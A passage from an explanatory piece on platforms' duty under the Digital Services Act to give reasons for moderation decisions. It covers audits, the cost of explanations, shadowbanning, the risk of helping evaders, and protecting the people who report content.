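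Auditors might be able to test whether a flag depends on the cited rule. Article 37 requires very large platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit, which covers Article 17 among other duties, and to give the auditors access to the data they need. For a sample of removals, an auditor could delete the cited rule and any rules that overlap with it, then see whether the flags remain.

### Cost and evasion

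Platforms make too many decisions for people to write a careful explanation of each one. The eight platforms in Trujillo and colleagues' audit submitted about 3.4 million statements a day. If employees had spent an extra 30 seconds on each statement, the platforms would have needed about 5,800 full-time staff for this work throughout the audit's six months.

Most of the information already exists, however. A moderator or a program has judged a particular post, often against a particular rule. Suzor and colleagues argue that it would be fairly easy to add a link to the post or an extract from it. A template can supply the rule's text and the appeal routes. Explaining why the content breaks the rule takes more work. A language model can write an explanation in seconds, but the reason it gives may not be the one behind the decision. A platform could reserve its employees' time for severe penalties,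 such as closing an account, and for cases where the software is unsure which rule applies.

Another objection is that giving reasons helps people evade enforcement. Some platforms hide spammers' posts without telling them, a practice known as shadowbanning, because a spammer who notices will open a new account. The DSA exempts deceptive bulk commercial spam from the duty to give reasons, but not content from other persistent offenders, such as a group that runs fake political accounts. A platform that knows how to contact these offenders must give them reasons.

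Secrecy also affects people who are not spammers. Seventeen of Suzor and colleagues' respondents suspected a shadowban or another undisclosed restriction. One of them, who advertised an organic farm shop, compared their Twitter posts in two browsers to find out which were missing.

How much a notice helps people evade moderation depends on what it reveals. If the baking forum's notice disclosed the word pattern its software looks for, the author could reword the comment to get past the software. Naming Rule 3 doesn't help them do this, because the reworded comment would still break the rule. An author who reads the rule and stops giving medical advice has complied with it, which is the forum's aim.

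Even without an explanation, someone determined could still post many versions of a comment and learn from which ones disappear. Highlighting the exact words that triggered the software would speed them up. The company can avoid this by quoting the whole sentence that broke the rule, which is enough for an honest user to understand the decision.

Notices can also endanger the people who report content. Suzor and colleagues describe how Cloudflare, an internet services company, passed on the names of people who had complained about a neo-Nazi website, which led to harassment campaigns against them. Article 17 lets a platform reveal who made a report only where this is "strictly necessary". The person who wrote the sourdough reply needs to know which rule it broke, but not which member reported it.
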